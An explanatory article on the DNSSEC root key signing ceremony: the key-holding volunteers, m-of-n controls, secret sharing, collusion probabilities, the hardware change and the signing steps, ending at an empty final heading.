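# The DNSSEC root key ceremony and its trusted community representatives

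## What is the DNS root key, and why is it used in a public ceremony?

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names that people can remember, such as iana.org, into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. Since July 2010, the DNS root zone, the top of this system, has carried digital signatures that let a computer check that an answer is genuine. Those checks start from a single cryptographic key, the root zone key signing key (KSK). The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit body that coordinates Internet names, keeps this key at two secure sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Its staff use the key about four times a year, in a scripted and filmed ceremony that needs volunteers from outside the organisation.

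### From a name to an address

Suppose someone types iana.org into a browser. The computer passes the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for users and usually belongs to their Internet provider. If the resolver has no recent answer in memory, it queries one of the root servers. These hold the root zone, a short file that lists the servers for every top-level domain, such as .org, .br and .com. The root server replies with the addresses of the .org servers. The resolver then queries a .org server, which replies with the addresses of the servers for iana.org, and one of those returns the address of the website. The resolver passes this address to the browser and keeps a copy for the next user.

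The original DNS design gives a resolver no way to tell a true reply from a forged one. An attacker whose forged reply arrives before the true one can make the resolver store a false address and give it to everyone who asks for that name until the stored copy expires. Engineers call this cache poisoning. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) gives phishing and redirected email as examples of what forged answers allow.

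The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) address this problem with digital signatures. The operator of a zone (a part of the directory under one administration) signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a record is unaltered. DNSSEC authenticates the records but does not encrypt them, so anyone can still read them.

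A public key that arrives over the same network as the record proves little by itself, because a forger could send a false key along with the false record. So the operator of each zone publishes, under its own signature, a digest of the key of the zone below: a short fingerprint, computed from the key, that no forger can feasibly match with a different key. For iana.org, a validating resolver (one that checks signatures as well as looking up names) goes through these steps:

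1. It begins with a copy of the root's public KSK, which its operator or software maker installed in advance. With this it checks the signature on the set of public keys that the root zone publishes. The set contains the KSK itself and a second key, the zone signing key (ZSK).
2. With the root's ZSK it checks the signature on the root zone's digest for .org.
3. It fetches .org's public keys and compares them with that digest. If they match, it uses them to check the signature on .org's digest for iana.org.
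4. It fetches iana.org's public keys, makes the same comparison, and uses them to check the signature on the address.

If a check fails, the user gets an error instead of an address. But if a domain's owner has never signed it, the zone above holds no digest for it, and the resolver accepts the answer unchecked. Verisign, which runs .com, has reported that only about 4 percent of .com names are signed, so the root key does not protect the rest from forged addresses.

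### A key with nothing above it

The root has no parent zone to publish a digest of its key, so a validating resolver must already hold a copy of the root's public KSK, called the trust anchor. The IETF's current standard for distributing it, *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2025), places the reason for trusting an anchor "outside the DNSSEC protocol". Cloudflare, an infrastructure company with an engineer who has volunteered at the ceremonies, likewise says that for the root "trust is assumed".

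Cryptography cannot justify resolvers' trust in the root key. A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key, but not who used it or how many copies exist. A thief with a copy could make signatures that resolvers could not distinguish from real ones. ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023) therefore says the key's value depends entirely on a guarantee that nobody has copied it. The evidence for that guarantee has to be a record of how people have handled the key since they created it. ICANN compares this to the chain of custody for police evidence. Staff seal every component in tamper-evident bags and film each time they open or move one.

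ICANN could do this work well in private, but it holds the ceremony in public so that outsiders don't have to rely only on its word. ICANN streams the ceremony live, auditors watch it, and people who do not work for ICANN attend in person. In *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the body that allocates Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, one of these outside participants describes checking seals and serial numbers and confirming that staff follow the procedure precisely.

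### Two keys, two operators

The root zone is signed with two keys, although one could in principle sign everything. The zone signing key (ZSK) signs the zone's contents, which change whenever a top-level domain moves its servers, so it must always be available. The key signing key (KSK) signs only the set of public keys, so it can be kept offline in a safe for the rest of the year.

The KSK is also harder to replace than the ZSK. A new ZSK needs one signature from the KSK, while a new KSK has to reach validating resolvers worldwide before it can take over. ICANN has replaced the KSK twice, in 2018 and in October 2026.

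Real records make the arrangement easier to picture. Cloudflare reproduces the root's entries from the late summer of 2015: two public keys, one of each kind, and beneath them a signature by the KSK that was valid from 30 August to 13 September. Such short lives limit how long an attacker could go on replaying old data, but they also mean that somebody must keep supplying new signatures. ICANN's staff make about three months' worth at a time. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the session of 12 August 2026 as the one that covered the last quarter of 2026. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the old name for the registry work that ICANN performs, and it survives as the name of the service.)

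Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN that uses ICANN's staff and buildings, operates the KSK, while Verisign operates the ZSK. PTI also manages the content of the root zone. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), PTI receives and validates change requests from top-level domain operators, and a separate Root Zone Maintainer then carries them out. Verisign is that maintainer and, according to its own practice statement for the ZSK (2024), also signs and distributes the root zone.

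Before a ceremony, Verisign sends its public ZSKs to PTI, which signs them with the KSK during the ceremony and returns them. The volunteers therefore witness the signing of Verisign's keys, not of the list of top-level domains.

The US Department of Commerce supervised both operators until October 2016. ICANN issued the first rules for managing the KSK in 2010 "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce", according to DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). ICANN's contract with the department lapsed on 30 September 2016, and no single government has supervised the ceremony since. Oversight passed to the companies, governments, engineers and users represented in ICANN's governance, and ICANN created PTI as part of the change.

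### The device and the volunteers

Each site keeps the private KSK in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that sign the data staff give them without revealing the key. According to the APNIC article, these devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering.

Switching on a hardware security module that stores the root key takes several people. Cryptographers call this threshold or m-of-n control, because at least m of the n credential holders must act together. It guards against one dishonest holder and lets the work continue when a holder is ill or misses a flight.

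Some of the holders are trusted community representatives, unpaid volunteers who are independent of the root's operators. They serve in two main roles:

- A crypto officer keeps a physical key to a safe deposit box inside one of the two facilities and attends its ceremonies. The box contains a smartcard that helps to activate the HSM. Each facility has seven crypto officers and needs three.
- A recovery key share holder keeps a smartcard bearing one share of the key that decrypts the KSK's backups, in case a disaster destroys every working device. There are seven of them, and recovery needs five.

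Neither role involves handling the KSK itself. ICANN's staff perform the signing, while the representatives unlock, watch and check.

### The launch in 2010

In April 2010, only three months before the signed root was due, ICANN (2010) announced that it would choose 21 volunteer representatives and some reserves, provisionally at first, to see whether the approach worked. Anyone affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the Commerce Department was ineligible. The stated aim was to improve "confidence and acceptance" of DNSSEC in the wider Internet community.

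IP-Watch's *ICANN's New Global Internet Security System* (2010) gave a more political explanation, reporting that ICANN turned to outsiders after critics objected that the master key would be made and stored only in the United States. The two explanations are broadly compatible, because a security system for the whole Internet needed resolver operators in every country to install its trust anchor, and many of them had no particular reason to trust an American contractor.

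The first ceremony took place in Culpeper on 16 June 2010. According to project slides kept by IANA, 30 people were in a small room, without laptops, from 1:25 to 8:25 p.m. Sixteen were representatives or their backups, and eleven were ICANN staff and contractors. ICANN (2010) reported that day that the volunteers had come from more than ten countries. Three cameras recorded the event for an outside audit. The group generated the first KSK and used it to sign VeriSign's first batch of keys. A second ceremony followed at El Segundo on 12 July, and the signed root went into service on 15 July.

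In a notice the week before, ICANN (2010) declared that a ceremony could succeed only if the representatives were satisfied that every step had been accurate and correct. ICANN did less to address the critics' complaint about geography. It brought in representatives from abroad, but still held the ceremonies in Virginia or California. Fifteen years later, the volunteer who wrote for APNIC was still raising the problem that both facilities lie within one political jurisdiction, whose government could keep foreign representatives out. The volunteer suggested considering a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

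### The "seven keys to the Internet"

In July 2010, British news outlets profiled Paul Kane, a businessman from Bath and one of the first seven people to hold a recovery card, and the Guardian ran a headline asking whether there was really a key to reboot the Internet. In February 2014, the same paper published a long article about seven people who hold the keys to worldwide Internet security. Engineers on a European mailing list sighed over it, but ICANN's Kim Davies, who now heads PTI, thought it did a great job with "a deathly boring procedure" (Davies, 2014, *the seven people who hold the keys to worldwide internet security*). Business Insider counted seven key holders and seven backups in *The internet is still actually controlled by 14 people*.

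The number seven comes from the 21 volunteers, who form three groups of seven. Two groups are crypto officers, one group for each facility, and the third holds the recovery key shares. But ICANN says around fifty people are directly involved in the ceremonies, and at least a dozen have to take part before anyone can use the key.

The story is less accurate about the keyholders' powers. A crypto officer's key opens a box in a guarded building and is not used between ceremonies. The root servers answer queries whether or not anyone opens that box, and a resolver that does not check signatures does not use the KSK. Five recovery cards together could restore a lost signing key from its backup, but they would not restart anything, because lookups would continue in the meantime with the signatures already published, until those expired.

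ICANN has been correcting the myth of the "seven keys" for years. ICANN's *The Problem with "The Seven Keys"* (2017) states that "there are no keys that cause the Internet to function (or not to function)", but the myth has not fully gone away. In *Key change* (2026), the journalist Mary Branscombe recalls that when IANA invited her to talk to Davies that year, she expected to be asked to help debunk it. Her article was about the replacement of the KSK, but it still appeared under a line about "the secret group that keeps the internet secure", even though the group meets on a public livestream.

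ICANN's denial is right about the people but a little too broad about the key. A validating resolver treats an expired or uncheckable signature as a possible forgery and withholds the answer. In July 2026 ICANN warned that networks whose validating resolvers lacked the new KSK would suffer "total DNS resolution failures". Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says* that during the pandemic ICANN's board saw a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could gather for the next ceremony. If nobody held a ceremony, the stock of signatures would run out after some months, and people who rely on validating resolvers would lose access to names until ICANN produced new signatures or the resolvers' operators turned off signature checking.

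## Who holds which keys and cards, and how many people must act together?

Three of a site's seven crypto officers must take part in every ordinary use of the root key, while five of the seven recovery key share holders are needed only if every working copy of the key fails. Press accounts of the "seven keys" treat these two groups as one.

### The crypto officers' boxes

Between ceremonies, an officer's credentials (the smartcards or electronic tokens that authorise work on the HSM) stay in the deposit box, in a numbered tamper-evident bag. Someone who stole the officer's metal key would still have to get into the guarded building, the locked cage and the safe to reach the box.

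As in many banks, the lock on each box needs two keys, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). The officer's metal key is the tenant key. The ceremony administrator, the employee who runs the session, has a guard key that fits every box at the site. The April 2025 edition of IANA's practice statement also requires three officers to be present before anyone opens any box.

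The three officers' credentials then go into the HSM one after another. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), enough officers must stay present while the device is active. "Crypto officer" is the name of both a volunteer role and a type of card used with the Keyper, the older of the two makes of HSM now in the safes. The "crypto officer" card adds or deletes keys, the "operator" card makes the device ready to sign, and the "security officer" card administers it.

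### The share holders' cards

For the Keyper, staff at each site keep two encrypted copies of the root key on smartcards, in sealed bags in the same safe as the HSMs. Decrypting these copies requires the storage master key, which no staff member has. The HSM that generated the storage master key then exported it as seven shares, one for each share holder.

Staff therefore have the encrypted copies, and the volunteers have the means to decrypt them. Five share holders who met in secret could at most rebuild the storage master key, but they would have no encrypted copies to use it on.

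In the 2022 procedure, the HSM exports two sets of shares, and each holder's sealed bag contains one share from each set. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* recommends keeping the card in a safe deposit box at a local bank, where theft, fire and flood damage are unlikely. A holder can take the card across a border, and IANA does not expect export rules to apply because the card contains only a small fragment of a key.

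According to IANA's 2022 staffing table, recovering the storage master key requires at least 14 people: five share holders, three crypto officers and six staff members.

### The staff who must also act

The volunteers are a minority of the people IANA relies on to protect the key from intruders. Each site has an equipment safe, which contains the HSMs and the encrypted backups, and a credentials safe, which contains the officers' boxes. Two employees, called safe security controllers, know the combination to the equipment safe, and two others know the combination to the credentials safe. No controller may know both combinations or serve at both sites.

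The controllers know the safe combinations but have no access to the safe room, a cage whose only entrance is from the ceremony room. The ceremony administrator can enter it only together with an internal witness, a trained employee who attests that everyone followed the script, and neither of them knows the combinations. The crypto officers have no right of entry anywhere in the facility, and staff escort them throughout.

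According to IANA's practice statement, access to the hardware takes "at least seven trusted persons from four different roles": one ceremony administrator, one internal witness, one controller for each safe, and three crypto officers. The 2022 procedure for a signing session adds a second witness and a system administrator, who deals with faulty equipment, for a total of nine. ICANN's public explanation puts the number at a dozen or more, perhaps because it includes people who attend without controlling access to anything.

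Nobody may fill two of these roles. The people who share control of the KSK may not share control of Verisign's zone signing key, and auditors may not share control of either key.

| Item | What it does | Who has it | Where it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private KSK | Signs the root's set of public keys | No person: it is inside the HSMs | Equipment safe at each site |
| Encrypted backups of the KSK | Restore the key to a new HSM | PTI | Equipment safe, in sealed bags |
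| Combination of the equipment safe | Gives access to HSMs and backups | Two safe security controllers per site | Known only to them |
| Combination of the credentials safe | Gives access to the deposit boxes | Two other controllers per site | Known only to them |
| Guard key | Opens any deposit box, together with its tenant key | Ceremony administrator | A safe place of the administrator's choosing |
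| Tenant key | Opens one deposit box, together with the guard key | One crypto officer | With the officer |
| Officer's credentials | Activate the HSM, with those of two other officers | No one between ceremonies | The officer's deposit box |
| Recovery share | Rebuilds the key to the backups, with four others | One recovery key share holder | Usually a bank's deposit box |

### One PIN for every card

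The PINs on the root's smartcards don't protect against theft, because IANA sets them all to 11223344 and publishes the number in its policy. The HSM doesn't verify who inserts the cards, so anyone who had three officers' cards and could reach the device could activate it.

Protection therefore depends on custody: the sealed bag, the deposit box with its two keys, the safe, the cage and the cameras. The policy gives no reason for the shared PIN, but it has practical advantages. An officer cannot make a card useless by forgetting a number. A successor can take over the card at once, and staff could use it after drilling open a box in an emergency, which a secret PIN would make harder. Publishing the PIN therefore puts keeping the root signed ahead of making the volunteers indispensable.

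### How to divide a secret

Secret sharing divides a key among several people so that no single share reveals any part of it, and the key can still be recovered if one share is lost. If ICANN had instead written the storage master key on paper and cut it into seven strips, each holder would know part of the key, and losing one strip would make it unreadable. The best-known method of secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in an equation. The following example uses small numbers and lets any three holders recover the secret.

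Let the secret be 5. All sums are modulo 13, meaning that one divides by 13 and keeps only the remainder. The person or machine dividing the secret picks two random numbers from 0 to 12, say 3 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x² (modulo 13).

Each holder receives the value of f at a different point, but nobody receives f(0), which is the secret. The first holder gets f(1) = 10. The second gets 6, the remainder when f(2) = 19 is divided by 13. The third also gets 6, because f(3) = 32 leaves the same remainder. Four more holders could receive f(4) to f(7).

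The first three holders recover it by calculating

3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 3·10 − 3·6 + 6 = 18 = 5 (modulo 13).

To see why this works, we can write the equation as f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the secret. The three shares are then s + a + b, s + 2a + 4b, and s + 3a + 9b. When the holders multiply them by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results, the terms in a cancel (3 − 6 + 3 = 0) and so do the terms in b (3 − 12 + 9 = 0), which leaves only s. Any other three of the seven shares also give the secret, with different multipliers.

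Suppose only the first two holders meet, with their 10 and their 6. The formula gives them 30 − 18 + f(3), so they know the secret equals 12 + f(3). But f(3) could be anything from 0 to 12. If it is 0 the secret is 12, if it is 1 the secret is 0, if it is 6 the secret is 5, and so on through all 13 possible secrets, each exactly once. Because the divider chose 3 and 2 at random, all 13 fit the two shares equally well. The two holders know no more about the secret than a stranger does, and a faster computer would not help them. They could still guess, with one chance in 13 of being right, but a real key has far too many possible values for guessing to be practical.

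A five-of-seven rule works in the same way, with four random numbers instead of two and terms up to x⁴.

### What is secret sharing and what is not

IANA's policy requires a five-of-seven "threshold secret sharing scheme" for the storage master key and for the domain key that does the same job on newer devices. No person or organisation may have the whole of either key while it protects a root key in use. The policy does not name the mathematical method, so Shamir's equation illustrates the principle but may differ from what the devices compute.

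It is less clear how the HSM enforces the officers' three-of-seven rule. According to the practice statement, PTI splits the "activation data" across the officers' credentials, but IANA does not call this secret sharing. The HSM might reconstruct a secret from three cards, or it might only check that three valid cards have been presented.

Each HSM stores the whole KSK in encrypted form, and the backups are also encrypted copies of the whole key. IANA does not divide the key among people, so the three-of-seven rule depends on the HSM to enforce it. Someone who could defeat the HSM's defences might not need any officer's card.

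### Why three, and why five?

A higher threshold makes it harder to gather enough holders, whether they are honest or corrupt. As a rough illustration, we can assume that each holder has a 0.8 probability of being available on a given day and, separately, a 0.1 probability of being corruptible. These figures are invented, and we also assume that one holder's absence or dishonesty doesn't affect the likelihood of another's.

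A group that needs three of its seven members fails to assemble if only zero, one or two of them can come. The chance of that is 0.2⁷ + 7·0.8·0.2⁶ + 21·0.8²·0.2⁵, or about 0.5 percent, where 7 and 21 are the numbers of ways to choose one person and two people from seven. The same method gives the other values in this table.

| Holders needed, of seven | Chance that enough are available | Chance that enough are corruptible |
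|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 57.7% | 0.0006% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 0.00001% |

The two thresholds suit their purposes fairly well. PTI has to sign every quarter, so it benefits from a 99.5 percent chance of assembling enough officers, and the guarded building where the officers' cards are kept compensates for the 2.6 percent risk. The share holders' cards are scattered among banks without that protection, which is a reason to require more of them. An 85 percent chance of assembling enough share holders on a given day is also easier to accept because they may never be needed.

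IANA calls "more than 3" of the seven officers to a ceremony, but not all of them, to allow for delayed flights. If it called four and each had a 95 percent chance of coming, at least the required three would attend 98.6 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, that would fall to 82 percent, but people who have accepted an invitation and booked a flight are more reliable than that. Getting three officers to an emergency ceremony is harder, because no contract obliges the volunteers to come. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks officers to be able to reach a facility for a ceremony held 48 to 72 hours after its announcement.

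The second facility improves availability but weakens security. Either site can use the key, so ICANN would fail to find a quorum only if both groups of officers fell short, which on these assumptions would happen about once in 46,000 attempts. But an attacker can also try both groups, and the chance that at least one contains three corruptible officers is 1 − 0.974², or about 5.1 percent, nearly double the figure for one site.

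These percentages cover only the officers. IANA's practice statement sets a target for the whole chain, which is that if 5 percent of trusted persons are dishonest, the probability that a colluding group exists should be below one in a million. The statement doesn't include the calculation. At 5 percent, the chance that three or more of a site's seven officers are dishonest is 0.38 percent. The attackers would also need an administrator, a witness and a controller for each of the two safes. If two people hold each of these four positions, the chance that a given position includes someone dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, and the chance that all four do is about 0.009 percent. Multiplying the officer and staff probabilities gives roughly 0.34 in a million for one site, which is well within the target.

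The margin is thin, however. The 2022 procedure states a preference for four administrators and four witnesses, and the sites may share them. With four people to approach in each role, the result rises to about 1.2 in a million.

In this calculation, the staff reduce the risk by a factor of about 11,000 and the officers by a factor of about 270. But independence is hardest to believe for the staff, because they work for the same organisation and could all receive the same improper order. The officers do not answer to that employer, so their part is probably worth more than its smaller factor suggests.

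A threshold can lose all its benefit when one cause affects every officer. If a closed border kept all seven officers away together 20 percent of the time, a quorum would be available 80 percent of the time whether it needed one officer or seven. If a single threat had a 10 percent chance of corrupting all seven, the chance of capture would be 10 percent at every threshold. The real figures lie somewhere between these and the ones in the table. The table overstates availability for volunteers who must all enter the United States to do their job.

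### From the Keyper to the Luna

Some of these arrangements follow from the design of one product, the Keyper. In April 2023 IANA learned that its manufacturer had stopped making it and planned no successor. ICANN had spares but did not want to depend on an unsupported device. According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), IANA tested two alternatives and preferred the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, mainly for its dedicated backup unit and its built-in display, which lets people in the room see what the device is doing.

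The Keyper cannot export its private key to another maker's device, so the new hardware needed a new root key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, engineers from Verisign and ICANN, calls this key KSK-2024 and says its deployment will end in October 2026. ICANN plans to keep the Keypers in the safes until 2027 and then destroy them.

| | Keyper | Thales Luna |
|---|---|---|
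| Backup medium | Smartcards | Dedicated backup HSMs |
| Protection of the backup | Storage master key | Domain key, with crypto officer credentials |
| Who can rebuild the protecting key | Five of seven share holders | Five of seven share holders or crypto officers |
| Officers' credentials at the two sites | Different | Identical |
| Security certification | FIPS 140-2, level 4 | FIPS 140-3, level 3 (under review in February 2024) |

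On the Keyper, one key determines which credentials a device accepts and another, the storage master key, encrypts the backups. The Luna's domain key serves both purposes. It also defines a group of devices, and a Luna will copy a root key only to another device in its group.

This makes the roles of the two groups of volunteers less distinct. Under ICANN's plan, every representative, including the share holders, receives a full set of Luna credentials (crypto officer, security officer, audit and domain). The practice statement now lets five of seven crypto officers rebuild the domain key, as well as five of seven share holders. Three groups of seven can therefore rebuild the key, when only one could before. On the earlier assumptions, this raises the chance that at least one group contains five corruptible members from 0.02 to 0.05 percent. That chance is still small, and such a group would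 also need staff to open the equipment safe.

The identical credentials could matter more, because the 5.1 percent figure for two sites assumes that all three corrupt officers belong to the same site. If the credentials at El Segundo are exact copies of those at Culpeper, any three different credentials from the set of seven would work together, even if they came from different sites. Each credential could then be obtained through either of two officers, and the chance that at least one of them is corruptible is 19 percent. The chance of finding three usable credentials would rise to 13.1 percent. ICANN considers the change acceptable because each officer's deposit box key still works at only one facility. A mixed group would first have to smuggle credentials from one guarded building into the other, so physical custody again provides protection that the cryptography does not.

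ICANN's plan states in one place that staff can clone a set of Luna credentials at any time, and in another that nobody can create a duplicate set after the first ceremony. *Thales Luna Credentials questions*, a post on an ICANN mailing list, suggests how both could be true. A Luna can divide a credential into several separate sets when first creating it, but afterwards can only copy an existing token, one for one. According to the post, the tokens would probably have no PIN, and IANA's policy now asks for one only "if required". Without a PIN, a copied token would work as well as the original, and the unbroken seal on the original's bag would be the evidence that nobody had copied it.

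The Luna also has a lower certificate than the Keyper. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, has four levels, and the fourth is the strictest. The Keyper reached level 4 under the second version of the standard. The Luna's maker sought level 3 under the third version, and the application was still under review in February 2024. ICANN was willing to generate the key anyway, assuming the certificate would arrive before the key went into use.

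According to ICANN, the main physical difference is that a level 4 device actively monitors for tampering, even when switched off, and erases its keys if it detects any. This requires constant power, so the device can lose its keys if its battery fails. A level 3 device still has a hard case and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover. ICANN argued that it needed no extra safeguards because it would respond the same way at either level if intruders physically reached an HSM.

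That argument works for a break-in that somebody notices, but it is weaker for an unnoticed one, which IANA's policy calls "completely unacceptable". A level 4 device might erase the key before an undetected intruder could extract it. With a Luna, more depends on whether the building's alarms and cameras, or the seal on the bag, reveal the intrusion in time for ICANN to replace the key.

IANA has changed its rules accordingly. The practice statement once required level 4 but now accepts level 3 under either version of the standard. The policy accepts level 3 only under the newer version. Both documents allow a device that is still awaiting its certificate, but the practice statement allows this only temporarily, when no suitable certified device is available.

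## What happens at a signing ceremony, step by step?

At a signing ceremony, staff and crypto officers take an HSM and its cards out of two safes, confirm that a file of public keys came from Verisign, sign those keys with the KSK, and lock everything away again. The signing takes a few minutes, and participants spend most of the remaining time getting the equipment out, checking it and putting it back.

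A recent example is the ceremony in Culpeper on Thursday 12 November 2026, which was scheduled to start at 1 p.m. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* lists a single objective, signing Verisign's zone signing key for the first quarter of 2027. IANA set aside four and a half hours for the session and another half-hour to discuss it with those present. Judging by the times in the log file names, staff began recording the HSM's output 52 minutes after the scheduled start and began signing after 85 minutes. They made four signing runs, the last beginning 14 minutes after the first.

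### The people in the room

A signing needs at least nine people, and others come to watch.

| Role | Who fills it | Part in the ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | One employee | Leads the group through the script and gives the command to sign |
| Internal witness | Two employees | Confirm that everyone follows the script, and initial the steps |
| Safe security controller | Two employees, one for each safe | Open and close the safes |
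| System administrator | One employee | Deals with equipment that fails |
| Crypto officer | At least three volunteers | Supply the cards that activate the HSM, and check seals |
| Verisign's representative | A Verisign employee | Reads out the fingerprint of Verisign's file |
| External witness, such as an auditor | Someone from outside ICANN and PTI | Watches, and attests that staff followed the procedure |
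| Staff witness | An ICANN or PTI employee with no other role | Does the same |

The list of roles has changed little since the beginning. The *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010) already described the administrator, safe controllers, system administrator and internal witness a month before the first ceremony.

The second internal witness is there because IANA's 2022 procedure forbids any employee to be alone in the ceremony room or in the safe room that opens off it. When the administrator and one witness go into the safe room, the system administrator and the other witness can stay with the visitors. This prevents a single employee from tampering with the equipment while everyone else is next door.

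Four officers, one more than the minimum, attended the April 2025 ceremony in Culpeper. One of them described it for LACNIC (2025), the body that allocates Internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean. Members of the public can also apply to watch from inside the room. For the November 2025 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* asked them to apply at least 45 days ahead and pay for their own travel. People with a formal role had priority for the few places.

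### Verisign's request

The work begins a month or two before the ceremony, when Verisign prepares a key signing request, a file that Duane Wessels of Verisign describes in CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The request divides the coming quarter into nine slots of about ten days. For each slot, it lists the public keys that the root zone will publish and the dates when the KSK's signature over them should take effect and expire.

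Verisign must sign every set of keys in the request with its active zone signing key to prove that it has the matching private key. If a copying error had garbled the public key, the signature check would fail. Without this check, PTI might approve a key that Verisign could not use, and resolvers would reject the root zone's records.

A forger could pass that test by sending PTI a request containing their own keys, because they would have the matching private keys. PTI's staff therefore calculate a fingerprint of the file and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a telephone call. An attacker would have to control both the file transfer and that channel to get a false request past this check.

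PTI writes the script and publishes a draft before the ceremony, so anyone watching can compare what staff do with what they planned.

### Opening the safes

Participants arrive about 90 minutes early and go through security. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*, they sign an attendance sheet before staff escort them to the ceremony room in the last 15 minutes. The live broadcast begins at the scheduled start.

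ICANN prescribes even small actions. In its script for the seventh ceremony, in September 2011, the internal witness first writes down the date and time from a wall clock that everyone can see. All later entries use the same clock, so a reader can match the script with the safe logs.

The administrator and the witness then take a safe controller and the crypto officers into the safe room. The controller opens the credentials safe, shielding the combination from the camera so that nobody can learn it from the recording. The controller takes a log out of the safe and enters a name, the date, the time, a signature and the reason for opening the safe, and the witness initials the entry. Anyone who opened the safe secretly would have to leave a gap in the log or forge two people's handwriting.

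Each officer and the administrator then open a deposit box together, so neither can remove a card alone. The second controller opens the equipment safe, and staff take out the HSM, a laptop and the disc with the laptop's operating system.

The cards and the HSM come out in tamper-evident bags, and the officers check each bag's seal and serial number. An intact seal is not enough, because a thief could copy a card and return it in a new bag of the same type. The new bag's number would not match the one recorded when staff last sealed the card. This check works only if that record is accurate and somebody compares the numbers carefully, which is tedious when there are many bags.

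### Starting the laptop and the HSM

The laptop starts from a DVD that it cannot write to, so a malicious program cannot be saved to the disc during one ceremony and run at the next. The disc could still contain a malicious program from the beginning, so IANA publishes the complete operating system, named coen, with its fingerprint. Outside experts can then examine the software and check their copy. For the November 2026 ceremony, IANA published two versions, 2.0.1 and 3.0.0.

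Staff connect the laptop to the HSM with two cables, one to carry data and one to let the laptop record the HSM's own messages. This gives PTI logs from both the device that holds the key and the computer that sends it commands. A discrepancy between them could reveal a fault or an unauthorised operation.

The administrator then activates the HSM with three officers' credentials. PTI's staff therefore cannot use the KSK by themselves, even though they control the building, the safes and the laptop. The officers must stay while the device is active, so staff cannot borrow the cards for one approved task and then carry out another in private.

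A new HSM goes through a separate test before staff put it in the safe with the others. They compare its serial number and the number on its shipping bag with details the manufacturer sent by another route. This makes it harder to substitute a doctored device during delivery. IANA published the script and recordings of one such test alongside those of the November 2026 ceremony.

### Thirty-two words read aloud

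Staff plug in a USB stick with Verisign's request. The signing program verifies Verisign's signatures, examines the properties of the keys and looks for a cryptographic link to the previous quarter's request. If it finds no link, PTI must contact a known person at Verisign before overriding the program.

The program then displays the dates for each slot, a short number that identifies each key, and the fingerprint of the whole file. The fingerprint is 32 bytes, usually written as 64 digits and letters. People easily lose their place in such a string, so the program also turns each byte into an English word. For the request that PTI signed in August 2022, the list began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". Words of two and three syllables alternate, which makes it easier to notice when a reader skips one or says two in the wrong order.

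Verisign's representative comes forward with the company's own copy of the 32-word list. Staff check the representative's identity and proof of employment to prevent an impostor from approving a false file. The representative reads the words aloud while the officers and other participants compare them with the screen. If all the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

The reading shows whether the file in the room is the one Verisign sent. If someone had replaced it on the way to PTI, in storage or on the USB stick, the words on the screen would differ from those on the representative's list. But the officers cannot tell from the words whether Verisign put the right keys in its request. They also depend on the signing program to display the fingerprint of the file it is about to sign, so the earlier software check is just as important.

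IANA's 2022 procedure doesn't require this reading if the program has checked the request against the previous one. Verisign's representative may also read the fingerprint over a speakerphone. The reading lets the volunteers confirm the match themselves instead of relying entirely on PTI's software, though a purely automatic check would be quicker and less prone to mishearing.

### Signing the keys

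The program sends each set of keys to the HSM, which signs it with the KSK. The result is a signed key response, a file with signatures for all nine slots.

An ordinary ceremony needs only one signing run. The November 2026 ceremony needed four because PTI was replacing the KSK. The first run was for going ahead with the next phase, another was for staying in the current phase for one more quarter, and two were for backing out of the change. The planned date for revoking the old key is 11 January 2027, according to slides from a May 2026 talk by ICANN's Roy Arends, published by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers.

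If each run covered the usual nine slots, the group produced 36 signed sets of keys for a quarter that needs nine. The spare sets let PTI and Verisign postpone a phase without calling an emergency ceremony, which would be hard to arrange with volunteers from several continents. They also complicate the session, since staff have to keep four similar files apart. The program makes a separate log for each run, and IANA states on the ceremony's page which option each log covers.

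### Returning the result and locking up

Staff save the response to a USB stick and give it to a member of the team that manages the KSK's security. IANA usually sends it to Verisign the next day. Verisign runs automatic checks and has people examine the result before loading the signatures into the system that publishes the root zone. These checks should catch a damaged or incorrect file with weeks left to correct it.

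Staff deactivate the HSM so it cannot sign anything more without three officers' cards. They put the equipment and the cards into new tamper-evident bags, sign and seal the bags, and return them to the safes. Nobody may leave the ceremony room until staff have finished, so no participant can walk out with a card before anyone notices it is missing.

The administrator or a member of the security team also copies the records while the internal witness watches. PTI keeps the copies at another location so that a fire or a dishonest employee at one site cannot destroy the only record. For the November 2026 ceremony, IANA published the annotated script, the logs and the recordings from three cameras.

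The participants then discuss what they could do better. Past discussions have led to changes as small as a plastic shield that hides the contacts of an SD card, according to the volunteer who wrote for APNIC.

### Departures from the script

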